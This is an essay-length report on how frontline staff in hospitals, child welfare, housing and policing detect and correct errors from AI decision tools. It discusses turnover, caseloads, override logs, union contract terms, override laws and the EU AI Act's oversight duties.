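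It also depends on the ward. *Nurse Turnover Is Rising Again*, on the nursing website Nurse.org, reports that emergency, behavioural health and telemetry units (where nurses monitor patients' hearts) together replace the equivalent of their whole staff about every four years. Duke's and Nevada's sepsis alerts went off in emergency departments. The average hospital has 43 nursing vacancies and takes more than two and a half months to recruit an experienced nurse.

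Child welfare agencies have a similar problem. Nebraska had 510 child protection case managers at the end of January 2023, and 11 had left their posts during the month, according to Nebraska DHHS's *CFS Caseworker Turnover Rates*. At that rate, a case manager would have nearly a one in four chance of leaving within a year. Neither group's turnover is extremely unusual, since the Texas State Auditor's Office (2026) reported 15.4 percent turnover across the whole Texas state workforce in the 2025 fiscal year.

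Nebraska's count includes people who took another position or a promotion. That is appropriate here, because a safeguard that depends on one person's knowledge of a tool is lost whether that person leaves the agency or changes jobs within it. A police unit loses the same safeguard when a detective who knows how often facial recognition goes wrong moves to a unit that doesn't use it. Good staff are presumably more likely to be promoted, so promotions may take an agency's best informal overseers away from the tools they know.

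Turnover also harms the people who stay. Florida's turnover fell by almost 12 percent in the latest year, but the state Department of Children and Families' *Child Protective Investigator Report* (2025) still describes how departures raise the remaining investigators' caseloads and make it harder to build a skilled workforce. An investigator who inherits a colleague's cases has less time for her own, and nobody has told her what the colleague learned about the tool.

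### Too many cases

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that psychologists had linked time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on decision aids well before the current tools. Many offices have both. Alaska passed a law in 2018 to reform its foster care system, and the legislature later added $20.7 million and 110 positions. A 2025 audit still found that 70 percent of experienced caseworkers had more than 13 cases, and many had two or three times that number, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska has failed to implement foster care reforms mandated in 2018 law* (2025).

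The California State Auditor examined a child welfare department whose late investigations took 187 days to begin on average. The department blamed vacancies and high caseloads. Staff who are that far behind are unlikely to spend an afternoon checking whether a risk score is right.

*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper, argues that child protection staff come to follow algorithmic advice by default because they are short of time. It uses national data from 2010 to 2023 to compare agencies that adopted screening algorithms with others, before and after adoption. The number of investigations did not rise, but investigators concluded substantially less often that abuse or neglect had taken place. The paper interprets this as a sign that agencies had become worse at their work.

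National child protection records don't fully support that reading, because they show how cases ended but not how long a screener spent on a referral or whether she looked at the score. Investigators may have confirmed fewer cases because the algorithm sent them to the wrong families, or because agencies began offering help without a formal finding.

The paper's pessimism also fits poorly with a newer experiment. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Fewer new reports of maltreatment followed. As in Colorado, this shows that a score can improve decisions without taking them over,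 though it doesn't show that the supervisors would have caught a wrong score.

Extra time is not enough if nobody asks the worker to account for how she used it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias weakens when people expect to justify their decisions to others. Workers on Colorado's teams had about 20 minutes and also had to persuade several colleagues, so it is hard to tell whether the time or the need to persuade others helped more.

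### Why fixes stay local

A worker who catches an error may do nothing to prevent the next one. The classic evidence comes from a study of hospitals that did not involve AI. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing.

The researchers saw 194 failures. They classed 166 as problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing or something was in her way. For example, a medicine had not arrived, or a diabetic patient had received an ordinary meal. The other 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or did not need to do.

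In 93 percent of the problems, the nurses got what they needed and went back to their patients without looking into the cause or telling anyone who could deal with it. They did something that might stop the problem from recurring in only 7 percent, or about 12 cases, even though the researchers counted merely mentioning it to a manager or the department responsible.

One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit. Her patients got clean beds and her colleagues got spare sheets, but the other unit had less linen and the people who supplied it never heard about the shortage.

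The nurses worked hard. Of those the researchers watched for a full shift, nine in ten stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually value. Nurses take personal responsibility for solving problems, hospitals staff their units with little time to spare, and managers leave capable people to get on with it. One nurse expected to hear "Solve it yourself" if she took a small complaint to her manager.

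The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that the most experienced nurses were especially good at dealing with such problems quickly. If the same is true of AI, employers may learn least from the workers who catch the most errors.

This problem is worse when a fault is rare, because each worker sees too few cases to notice a pattern. Suppose a new fault in the housing office's fraud tool affects one claim in 500, and each caseworker handles 1,000 claims a year. She will see the fault about twice, months apart, and will probably take it for a couple of odd cases. Fifty caseworkers will see it about 100 times between them. Anyone who saw all 100 cases would spot the pattern, but nobody will if each caseworker corrects her own without reporting them.

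The study is small and more than 20 years old, so the share of problems that nurses report may have changed. It is also unclear whether staff would report a wrong AI output more or less often than missing linen. Complaining about a tool is less awkward than complaining about a colleague, but a wrong score often isn't as obvious as a missing sheet. A caseworker who broke the suspension rule to protect a tenant also has a good reason to keep quiet about it.

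### Discretion that does harm

A worker can have skill, time and attentive managers and still use her discretion badly. Most of the bail judges did worse by overriding their tool than they would have done by following it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports Stevenson and Doleac's finding that in criminal sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. A judge might have a legitimate reason to be more lenient with a 19-year-old, but not to treat defendants differently by race.

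Workers can also do harm through the outputs they accept. They may, for example, follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. The two researchers tested for it in the Netherlands with predictions of teachers' performance.

In the first experiment, 605 members of the public saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. People followed it no more often when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 people, also showed no sign of it. This experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background as well, and participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This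 tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, and selective adherence did not appear. The researchers think officials may have been on their guard because a scandal had just broken over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. Perhaps officials are also more careful than the public, or the earlier finding was due to chance. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, and they found selective adherence only in a group that was not made up of officials.

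There is stronger evidence for a milder form of this problem among frontline staff. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *Just Like I Thought* that these workers trust AI advice more when it agrees with what they already think. When a worker and the tool make the same mistake, the tool's agreement makes the worker more confident in it.

Selective checking can reduce wrong decisions and still be unfair. Suppose the housing tool wrongly flags 20 claims from each of two ethnic groups, and caseworkers clear 15 of the wrong flags in one group and 5 in the other. Wrong suspensions fall from 40 to 20, and both groups are better off than if caseworkers had obeyed every flag. But 15 of the remaining 20 are in one group, and the caseworkers created that entire gap. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff narrowed a gap that the tool would have widened. A comparison with full obedience therefore needs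 separate results for each group to detect either effect.

### Are informal arrangements more robust than they look?

Some researchers would object that this account makes informal checking sound weaker than it is. Erik Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite, who study resilience in healthcare, argue that hospitals are safe most of the time because staff keep adjusting their work to conditions that procedures don't cover. On this view, studying only the failures is a mistake, because the same adjustments produce the far more numerous successes.

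Informal arrangements can adapt to problems that are hard to plan for. Nobody at Duke could have written down in advance how a nurse should raise a false alarm with an irritable doctor, but the nurses worked it out within months. A rigid procedure would probably have worked less well. The staff who enrolled Americans in health insurance while the software was crashing adapted faster than any contract could have been changed.

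But when workers adapt successfully, the time and effort it takes can go unnoticed. Tucker and Edmondson describe an "illusory equilibrium" in which a nurse deals with a problem and everything seems to be in balance, but the same problem then comes back. Nurses in their study lost about 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented. Exhaustion builds slowly, and by the time nurses start to leave, managers may not connect their departure with years of missing supplies.

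Resilience researchers David Woods and Matthieu Branlat list three ways in which adaptive systems fail: people run out of capacity to adapt when problems arrive faster than they can respond, they make adjustments that work locally but harm the whole system, or they stick to habits that used to work. Allegheny's hotline came close to the first in late 2017, when screeners sorted referrals into piles. The nurse who borrowed the linen is a small example of the second.

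The third is the most worrying with AI, because staff who have adapted to a familiar kind of error may still miss a new one. To adapt, they need to see the error repeatedly and find out that it was an error. Suppose the housing caseworkers have learned that the fraud tool is usually wrong about houses split into flats, so they phone for a lease and clear the flag. Then the vendor updates the tool, and it stops detecting a common type of forged payslip. The caseworkers' routine won't catch this, because it starts with a flag and the tool no longer flags these payslips. If the update also fixed the address problem, caseworkers may keep clearing flags out of habit when the flags are now correct.

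Tucker and Edmondson distinguish problems, which people notice because something they need is missing, from errors, which by definition people don't know they are making at the time. Informal arrangements are therefore likely to be good at handling a tool that crashes, leaves a field blank or raises obviously silly alerts, but much worse at handling one whose mistakes look normal. Allegheny corrected its missing scores within four months, while wrong scores kept appearing for more than two years.

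### How to find out what share of errors staff catch

None of the cases gives a trustworthy figure for the share of AI errors that frontline staff catch. To calculate that share, an agency needs to know how many wrong outputs staff corrected and how many there were in total, as with facial recognition matches.

Override logs can help with the first number. The second is harder to find because it includes every wrong output that staff accepted and every case in which the tool should have raised an alert but didn't. To find it, an agency would have to keep the tool's unedited output, draw a random sample from all its cases, including unflagged ones, and have independent reviewers determine the right answer without seeing the output or the worker's decision.

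The sample would need to be large. If the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, 1,000 cases will contain about 50 errors. If staff caught 30 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 370 errors, or about 7,400 cases. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 3,700 hours, about two years' work for one person. Reviewers could save time by sampling more of the kinds of case where errors are common and weighting the results accordingly.

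For AI-written notes, there is a cheaper way to estimate the share of errors that workers catch. Suppose social workers correct 60 errors in a batch of drafts, while reviewers who compare the same unedited drafts with the recordings find 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. The social workers caught 30 of the reviewers' 50, or 60 percent. If they caught the same share of the errors that the reviewers missed, the drafts contained about 100 errors. They probably caught a smaller share of those, because errors that reviewers miss tend to be subtle and easy for social workers to miss too, so 60 percent is likely too high.

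For bail, child protection and other decisions that change what happens next, reviewers often can't establish the right answer. Researchers can still test whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) does this in a college admissions field experiment, without judging whether the algorithm or the human is right. An agency with two equally accurate models could do something similar by showing staff one model's score, chosen at random, wherever the two disagree. If decisions follow the score shown, staff are passing the tool's arbitrary variation on to the public, and if decisions stay the same, staff are keeping that variation from affecting them. The agency wouldn't have to give staff a score known to be wrong.

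The agency would also have to count mistaken overrides to make a full obedience comparison. To learn how much of the checking is informal, it would need to know how long each check took and how much time the job allowed for it. Staff may be reluctant to report this if they have been checking during lunch or breaking a rule to do it.

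## Ways to make frontline checking last

Staff have less reason to hide their checking if a contract or law entitles them to check the AI's work. American nurses' unions have begun to get such entitlements in writing.

### What nurses' contracts protect

On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract, eleven days after voting overwhelmingly to authorise a strike. The contract covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners and includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). The staffing protection matters because a hospital could use the time a tool saves to give each nurse more patients, leaving less time to check the tool. The protection for clinical judgment should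 help a nurse who refuses to act on an alert, as Adam Hart did in Nevada.

In American workplaces, the union normally enforces such terms by filing a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. If the two sides can't settle, an outside arbitrator usually decides. This works only after somebody has noticed a breach. The union's summary of the AI agreement also doesn't mention time to check outputs, records of overrides or any way to get a faulty tool corrected. Without these, a nurse could have the right to disregard a bad alert, but nobody else might learn that it was bad.

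Other parts of the contract may help checking as much as the AI terms do. The hospital agreed to increase staffing across its units and to stop making nurses switch between day and night shifts in the same week. Pay will rise by nearly 16 percent on average, and by at least $8 an hour for nurses licensed for more than five years. If those nurses stay because of the raise, the hospital will keep the people most likely to know which alerts to distrust.

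Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, won contract terms on AI in early 2026 after a 41-day strike, and they have already had to test them. According to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), Montefiore may not require AI that overrides reasonable clinical decision-making, and it must meet the union if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care. In May it told 12 nurses that it was eliminating their jobs. They worked in utilization review, reading patients' records and making the case for insurers to pay for treatment. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), believes that software from a contractor, Datavant, will replace them. The union's first grievance alleges that Montefiore sent the layoff notices without holding the required meeting.

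It is unclear whether the AI terms apply. A hospital spokesperson called the tool a "nonclinical program" that helps with paperwork, according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), and one nurse said management had denied that it was AI. Montefiore's executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses. A clause about AI is hard to enforce if the employer can buy a service without finding out how it works. A better clause would cover any software that scores, recommends or drafts, whatever the vendor calls it, and would require the hospital to find out how it works. It would also help if nurses had their own list of the tools on their wards, and Wells and Park include a guide to making one.

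The Montefiore dispute also shows that a right to use clinical judgment does little for someone who has lost their job. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, had worked there for 39 years. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), she asks the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". That would keep the check in place, whichever nurse did it.

Some agreements give staff a say before a tool arrives. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that, according to the union, the 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, bars the use of AI without union approval. A veto strongly protects against bad tools, but a union could also use it to block a good one, such as the CONCERN system that passes on nurses' worries.

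A 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 workers, relies on participation instead. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, workers have input at every stage, from identifying problems to designing tools and training staff. A small group of senior people sets the strategy, and thousands of frontline teams suggest problems that AI could solve. Kaiser is also upgrading a project tracker so that everyone can see which pilots are under way. If the tracker also recorded faults, hospitals could learn of problems that others had already found. There is no evidence yet on whether staff catch more errors under the agreement, and having a say in which tools Kaiser buys doesn't determine how managers treat a nurse whose calls run long.

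### Laws on overriding a tool

In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, 29 percent of respondents said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgment, according to Healthcare Brew. California's legislature passed two bills on the subject in 2026. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stronger one, AB 2575, according to the physician Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). He signed the other, AB 1979, which National Nurses United describes as ensuring that licensed professionals can still exercise their judgment when a decision-support system informs a patient's care.

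AB 2575 would have protected workers who use that judgment, according to an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). An employer could not have retaliated against a worker for overriding an output when she judged that right for the patient, or for asking to override it. Nor could it have retaliated against her for following an output from a tool it had provided or approved. Workers, including nurses without a union, could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. According to the union, developers and employers could not have escaped liability by blaming the worker.

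Protecting workers whether they follow or override the AI makes sense, because a nurse who faces punishment only for overriding will tend to obey. The drawback is that if she is safe either way, fear of blame no longer gives her a reason to check. But Albright's bail study suggests that blame falls unevenly anyway, since judges who follow a lenient recommendation are partly shielded from blame if the release goes wrong. Holding employers responsible for the tools they approve would at least put pressure on the organisations that can replace those tools.

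Washington State took another approach, reserving certain decisions for people. Under a law described by Holland & Knight (2026), an American law firm, health insurers may not rely solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care when a doctor seeks approval for it in advance. Only a licensed or qualified health professional may refuse the request, and the AI system must undergo periodic performance reviews. This would rule out an insurer's version of Robodebt, in which software refuses people by itself, but a professional could still approve a hundred refusals an hour.

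The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in 2025, sought to protect health professionals' independent judgment when they override AI. Like the California bills, it covered only health workers, so it would not have protected a housing caseworker or a detective.

### The European Union's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of work and states what an overseer needs. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes tools for deciding who gets public benefits, prioritising emergency patients and identifying people remotely by their faces.

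Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a welfare office, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers before introducing the system in their workplace.

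Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that year, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Article 26 could turn much informal oversight into formal oversight, because it would require assigning the checking to a person with the power to act on it. But the Act does not say how much time that person must have. Time could count as "support", yet an office that gave its reviewer two minutes per file could claim to comply until a regulator or court disagreed.

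The Act would also not cover several systems that frontline staff have had to correct. It excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so Robodebt would probably have fallen outside it. The high-risk list focuses on assessments of individuals, so it does not clearly include maps of risky places like the Dutch police's. A tool that only drafts case notes will often not be covered either, even though a false report of suicidal thoughts can affect a family as much as a wrong score.

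### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some forbid decisions by software alone, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

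Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and add their own biases, and neither training nor explanations of the output reliably fix this. The mid-Atlantic bail court fits his argument, since most of its judges did worse than the tool even though they could override it at will.

He also argues that oversight policies make poor tools look acceptable. An agency can answer almost any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, that person takes the blame, and the officials who bought the tool don't have to defend it. The Dutch police, for example, publicly listed among their safeguards the staff who interpreted their crime maps, although at one station those staff had largely stopped using the predictions.

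Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before adopting the tool. The public would review this justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. A police force that wanted facial recognition, for example, might have to run mock cases and show that its detectives reject false matches. If half the detectives sought a warrant for an innocent lookalike, a rule calling the match "only a lead" would not be enough.

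This is a better test than asking whether a human is in the loop, but frontline knowledge is still needed. A test before launch covers only the tool and data available at the time. Allegheny's false zeros came from queries to a live database, so a trial on clean historical records could have missed them. After launch, vendors update tools, criminals change their methods, and landlords split houses into flats. The person who sees the tenant or the patient is often the first to encounter the effects of these changes.

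Frontline staff also know things that should shape the test. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes this point about emergency triage in Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. A specialist in health records can explain how an alert moves through the software, but a triage nurse knows what happens when it arrives while she is assessing a patient. Duke's designers did not foresee that nurses would need to read a patient's record before every call.

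Green's proposal and this reply are fairly compatible, since an agency can demand evidence before launch and still listen to its staff afterwards. They differ mainly on what to do when there is no good evidence that oversight works. Green would not allow the tool, while an agency that trusts its staff might launch it and rely on them to cope. The record of such arrangements supports Green's position for decisions that can jail someone or cut off their income. A cautious pilot seems enough for a tool that drafts shift notes.

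*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that accommodates both, with at least three layers of oversight. In the first, someone corrects individual outputs as they arrive. In the second, developers or others look at many cases together and change the tool, the task or the organisation. In the third, compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. Most of the frontline workers who caught errors worked in the first layer, but their agencies lacked a working second layer.

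The framework defines oversight as deliberate, meaning that it must be explicitly assigned and "does not arise incidentally". That is sensible advice for designing oversight but would be a poor way to find existing oversight, because it excludes checks like the housing caseworker's phone call. An agency that listed only its assigned safeguards might cut the staff whose unassigned checks were keeping the tool safe.

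### An override log that finds a fault

A log of overrides is the simplest link between the first layer and the second. Each entry needs the tool's version and unedited output, and the worker's decision and reason. Suppose a city's 200 housing caseworkers receive 2,000 fraud flags a month, about ten each. After a vendor update, the tool starts to count some tenants with two surnames as two households, which adds 50 wrong flags a month. Staff override half of them and suspend payment on the rest.

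| | Month before the update | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,000 | 2,050 |
| Overrides | 200 (10%) | 225 (11%) |
| Overrides with the reason "one household counted twice" | 6 | 31 |

No caseworker is likely to spot this. If the flags are distributed at random, almost four in five caseworkers see none of the wrong ones that month, and only about 3 percent see more than one. A manager watching the overall override rate would not notice much either, but overrides for one reason have risen fivefold. If that reason normally comes up six times a month, chance would produce 12 or more in only about 2 percent of months, and would almost never produce 31.

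An analyst who opens the 31 files finds that 25 of the tenants have two surnames. She then searches all recent flags for other tenants with two surnames and finds the 25 whose payments the office suspended. So the log can also help people whose own caseworkers missed the error.

This works only if the reasons are specific and somebody reads the log. If everyone closed flags with "documents received", as the housing caseworker did, the log wouldn't show the pattern. The office would still need to sample unflagged claims, because forged payslips that the tool missed wouldn't appear in the log.

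Allegheny's supervisors had to justify each rejected flag in writing, but their written reasons could not reveal the missing flags either. There is little direct evidence on how often override logs lead to better tools. The argument for keeping them relies mostly on arithmetic like this, which is strong for frequent, similar faults but weak for rare ones.

### A route to someone who can fix the tool

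A log is of little use if nobody acts on it. The Dutch data scientists dismissed the intelligence officers' complaints, and Centrelink's managers did not act on staff warnings. Rotterdam's coaches had a working way to get changes made, but it favoured changes that suited every team.

These cases suggest that a reporting route needs a named person who receives each report and has the power to change the tool or suspend its use. Workers should get an answer to their reports, even if the answer is no, because people stop reporting when nothing happens. Fixing a serious fault should not depend on whether it is more popular than requests for new features. An agency can put much of this in its contract with the vendor, for instance by requiring a reply within 30 days and notice of every update. Because the evidence consists of case studies, it shows how routes fail more clearly than how much a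 working one helps.

### Protected time

All checking takes time, but there is hardly any evidence on the effect of protected time alone. The Colorado trial cannot separate that effect from the effect of group discussion.

It is at least easy to work out how much time an office needs:

*hours of checking = outputs to check × minutes for a proper check ÷ 60*

If each of the 2,000 monthly flags takes 15 minutes to check, the housing office needs 500 hours a month, or two and a half hours per caseworker. That is feasible as long as managers don't cut those hours when the queue grows. If the office can't spare the hours, it should set the tool to raise fewer flags. Before Robodebt, the limited number of compliance officers restricted the number of cases in a similar way.

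### Team review

The Colorado trial is the best evidence for deciding in groups, although it did not compare groups with individuals. Linda Skitka and colleagues compared the two in 2000, using a simulated cockpit with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Two-person crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone.

The difference may be what the second person contributes. Colorado's team members had separate tasks, whereas two people watching the same display have less to tell each other. This is a problem for one of the AI Act's stricter rules. It requires at least two competent people to verify a facial recognition match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police. If both compare the same two photographs of lookalikes, they may well make the same mistake. It would be better if one of them looked only for evidence of where the suspect was.

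Team review is also expensive, so an office would do well to save it for difficult cases.

### Practice without the tool

The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies reached different conclusions about whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. People in aviation have worried about the same question for longer. In a 2014 simulator study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots on flying without their usual automation. The pilots' manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

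If caseworkers are similar, they need to practise judging cases from the records, and an occasional day of typing notes by hand will not do much for them. An agency could hide the tool's score on a random tenth of cases until the worker has recorded her own decision, then show her the score and let her change her mind. This maintains the skill and lets the agency compare decisions made with and without the tool. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues provides some support for this approach. Designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance, but participants liked those designs least, so an office should expect complaints.

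Practice also helps when the tool is unavailable. Mission Hospital lost power for several days during Hurricane Helene in 2024, and its staff charted on paper. Hannah Drummond, a nurse and union representative there, told Healthcare Brew that the staff would have been in serious trouble if they had come to rely on generative AI.

### Planted test errors

Airports occasionally show security screeners images of weapons that are not in the bag. This tests whether screeners are paying attention and gives them more practice at finding something rare. That matters because rare targets are easier to miss. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Workers who oversee an AI tool that is nearly always right are in much the same position, because its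 errors are rare.

Seeing errors seems to help people check automated advice too. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some participants see a diagnostic aid fail during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. This was a small laboratory study, and there seems to be no comparable trial among caseworkers or nurses.

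Another advantage of planted errors is that the agency knows the right answer. If it plants 40 errors and staff catch 26, the catch rate is 65 percent, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Staff probably catch a smaller share of real errors, because invented ones tend to be more obvious.

Somebody could act on a planted error. A false sepsis alert about a real patient could lead to treatment the patient doesn't need, or take a nurse away from someone seriously ill. Such tests belong in mock files, or in systems that reveal the test before a decision takes effect. In AI-drafted notes, the software could insert one false sentence and block the worker from signing until they remove it. Even with these safeguards, the office should tell staff that tests occur, or they will feel tricked.

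### Protection from reprisal

A right to override has little value if workers expect to be punished for using it. The clearest evidence on speaking up comes from research on medication errors. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson compared hospital units and found that those with better-regarded nurse managers recorded more errors, probably because nurses there were more willing to report them. A manager who judged units by their error counts would then have penalized the units that reported errors more openly.

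Since 1976, American aviation has protected people who report safety problems. Pilots, controllers and others can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which has no power to discipline them. The aviation regulator does not use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

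An agency could copy this by letting an outside body, or at least a separate office, receive reports about its AI tools. Staff would have more reason to trust such a promise if it were in a union contract or a law. AB 2575 would have covered retaliation for overrides, but a worker would still have had to show that the override caused her bad shifts or poor appraisal.

### When records of checking discourage it

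Formalising frontline checks can discourage workers from disagreeing with the tool. The log that reveals a fault in the tool also shows how often each caseworker disagreed with it and how long she took. A manager under pressure to clear the queue might ask why one caseworker overrides twice as many flags as her colleague. She may be careless or have harder cases, but if the question comes up at her appraisal, she will probably start accepting more flags. Kaiser's advice nurses described something similar, saying that colleagues had lost marks for going against the software.

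Asking for reasons can have the same effect without any threat. In a trial published in 2016 by Daniella Meeker and colleagues, some clinicians had to justify prescribing antibiotics for infections that rarely need them. They typed a short explanation, which appeared in the patient's record. Their rate of needless prescribing fell from 23 percent to 5 percent, a drop 7 points larger than in practices without the requirement. This was a success, because the prescriptions were usually mistakes. But overrides are often good decisions, and having to explain them can deter workers from making them. The effect isn't certain, since Allegheny's staff often rejected mandatory flags despite the extra work.

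An agency could ask workers for a reason on every override and on an equal number of randomly chosen acceptances, so that they cannot save time by accepting the AI's recommendation. Workers could pick from a list of specific reasons, which takes seconds, or write a comment if none fits. The list should include "I doubted this but had no time to check" and "I disagreed but had no place to offer", because these entries record errors that ordinary override logs leave out.

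The surveillance problem calls for limits on who sees what. Analysts looking for faults need the tool's version and the reasons staff gave, but seldom a caseworker's name. Line managers could see office-wide totals, without override-rate targets or individual rankings. California offers some legal support for such limits. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor signed rules restricting how employers use AI to dismiss, override or monitor workers.

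Complete anonymity would go too far, however. Most of the bail judges overrode their tool badly, and some workers may override it more readily for one ethnic group than another. An office could detect this problem from a log without names, but could not identify who needs retraining. As a reasonable compromise, an independent auditor could hold the names and reveal them only for reasons that staff have been told in advance, such as a persistent difference in override rates between ethnic groups that the cases do not explain.

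The hardest entries to protect are those in which a worker broke a rule to do the right thing. An accurate log would show that the housing caseworker ignored the suspension rule. If the office disciplines her, her colleagues will go back to writing "documents received". The office could instead treat a run of such entries as evidence against the rule and let caseworkers make one phone call before they suspend anyone's rent.
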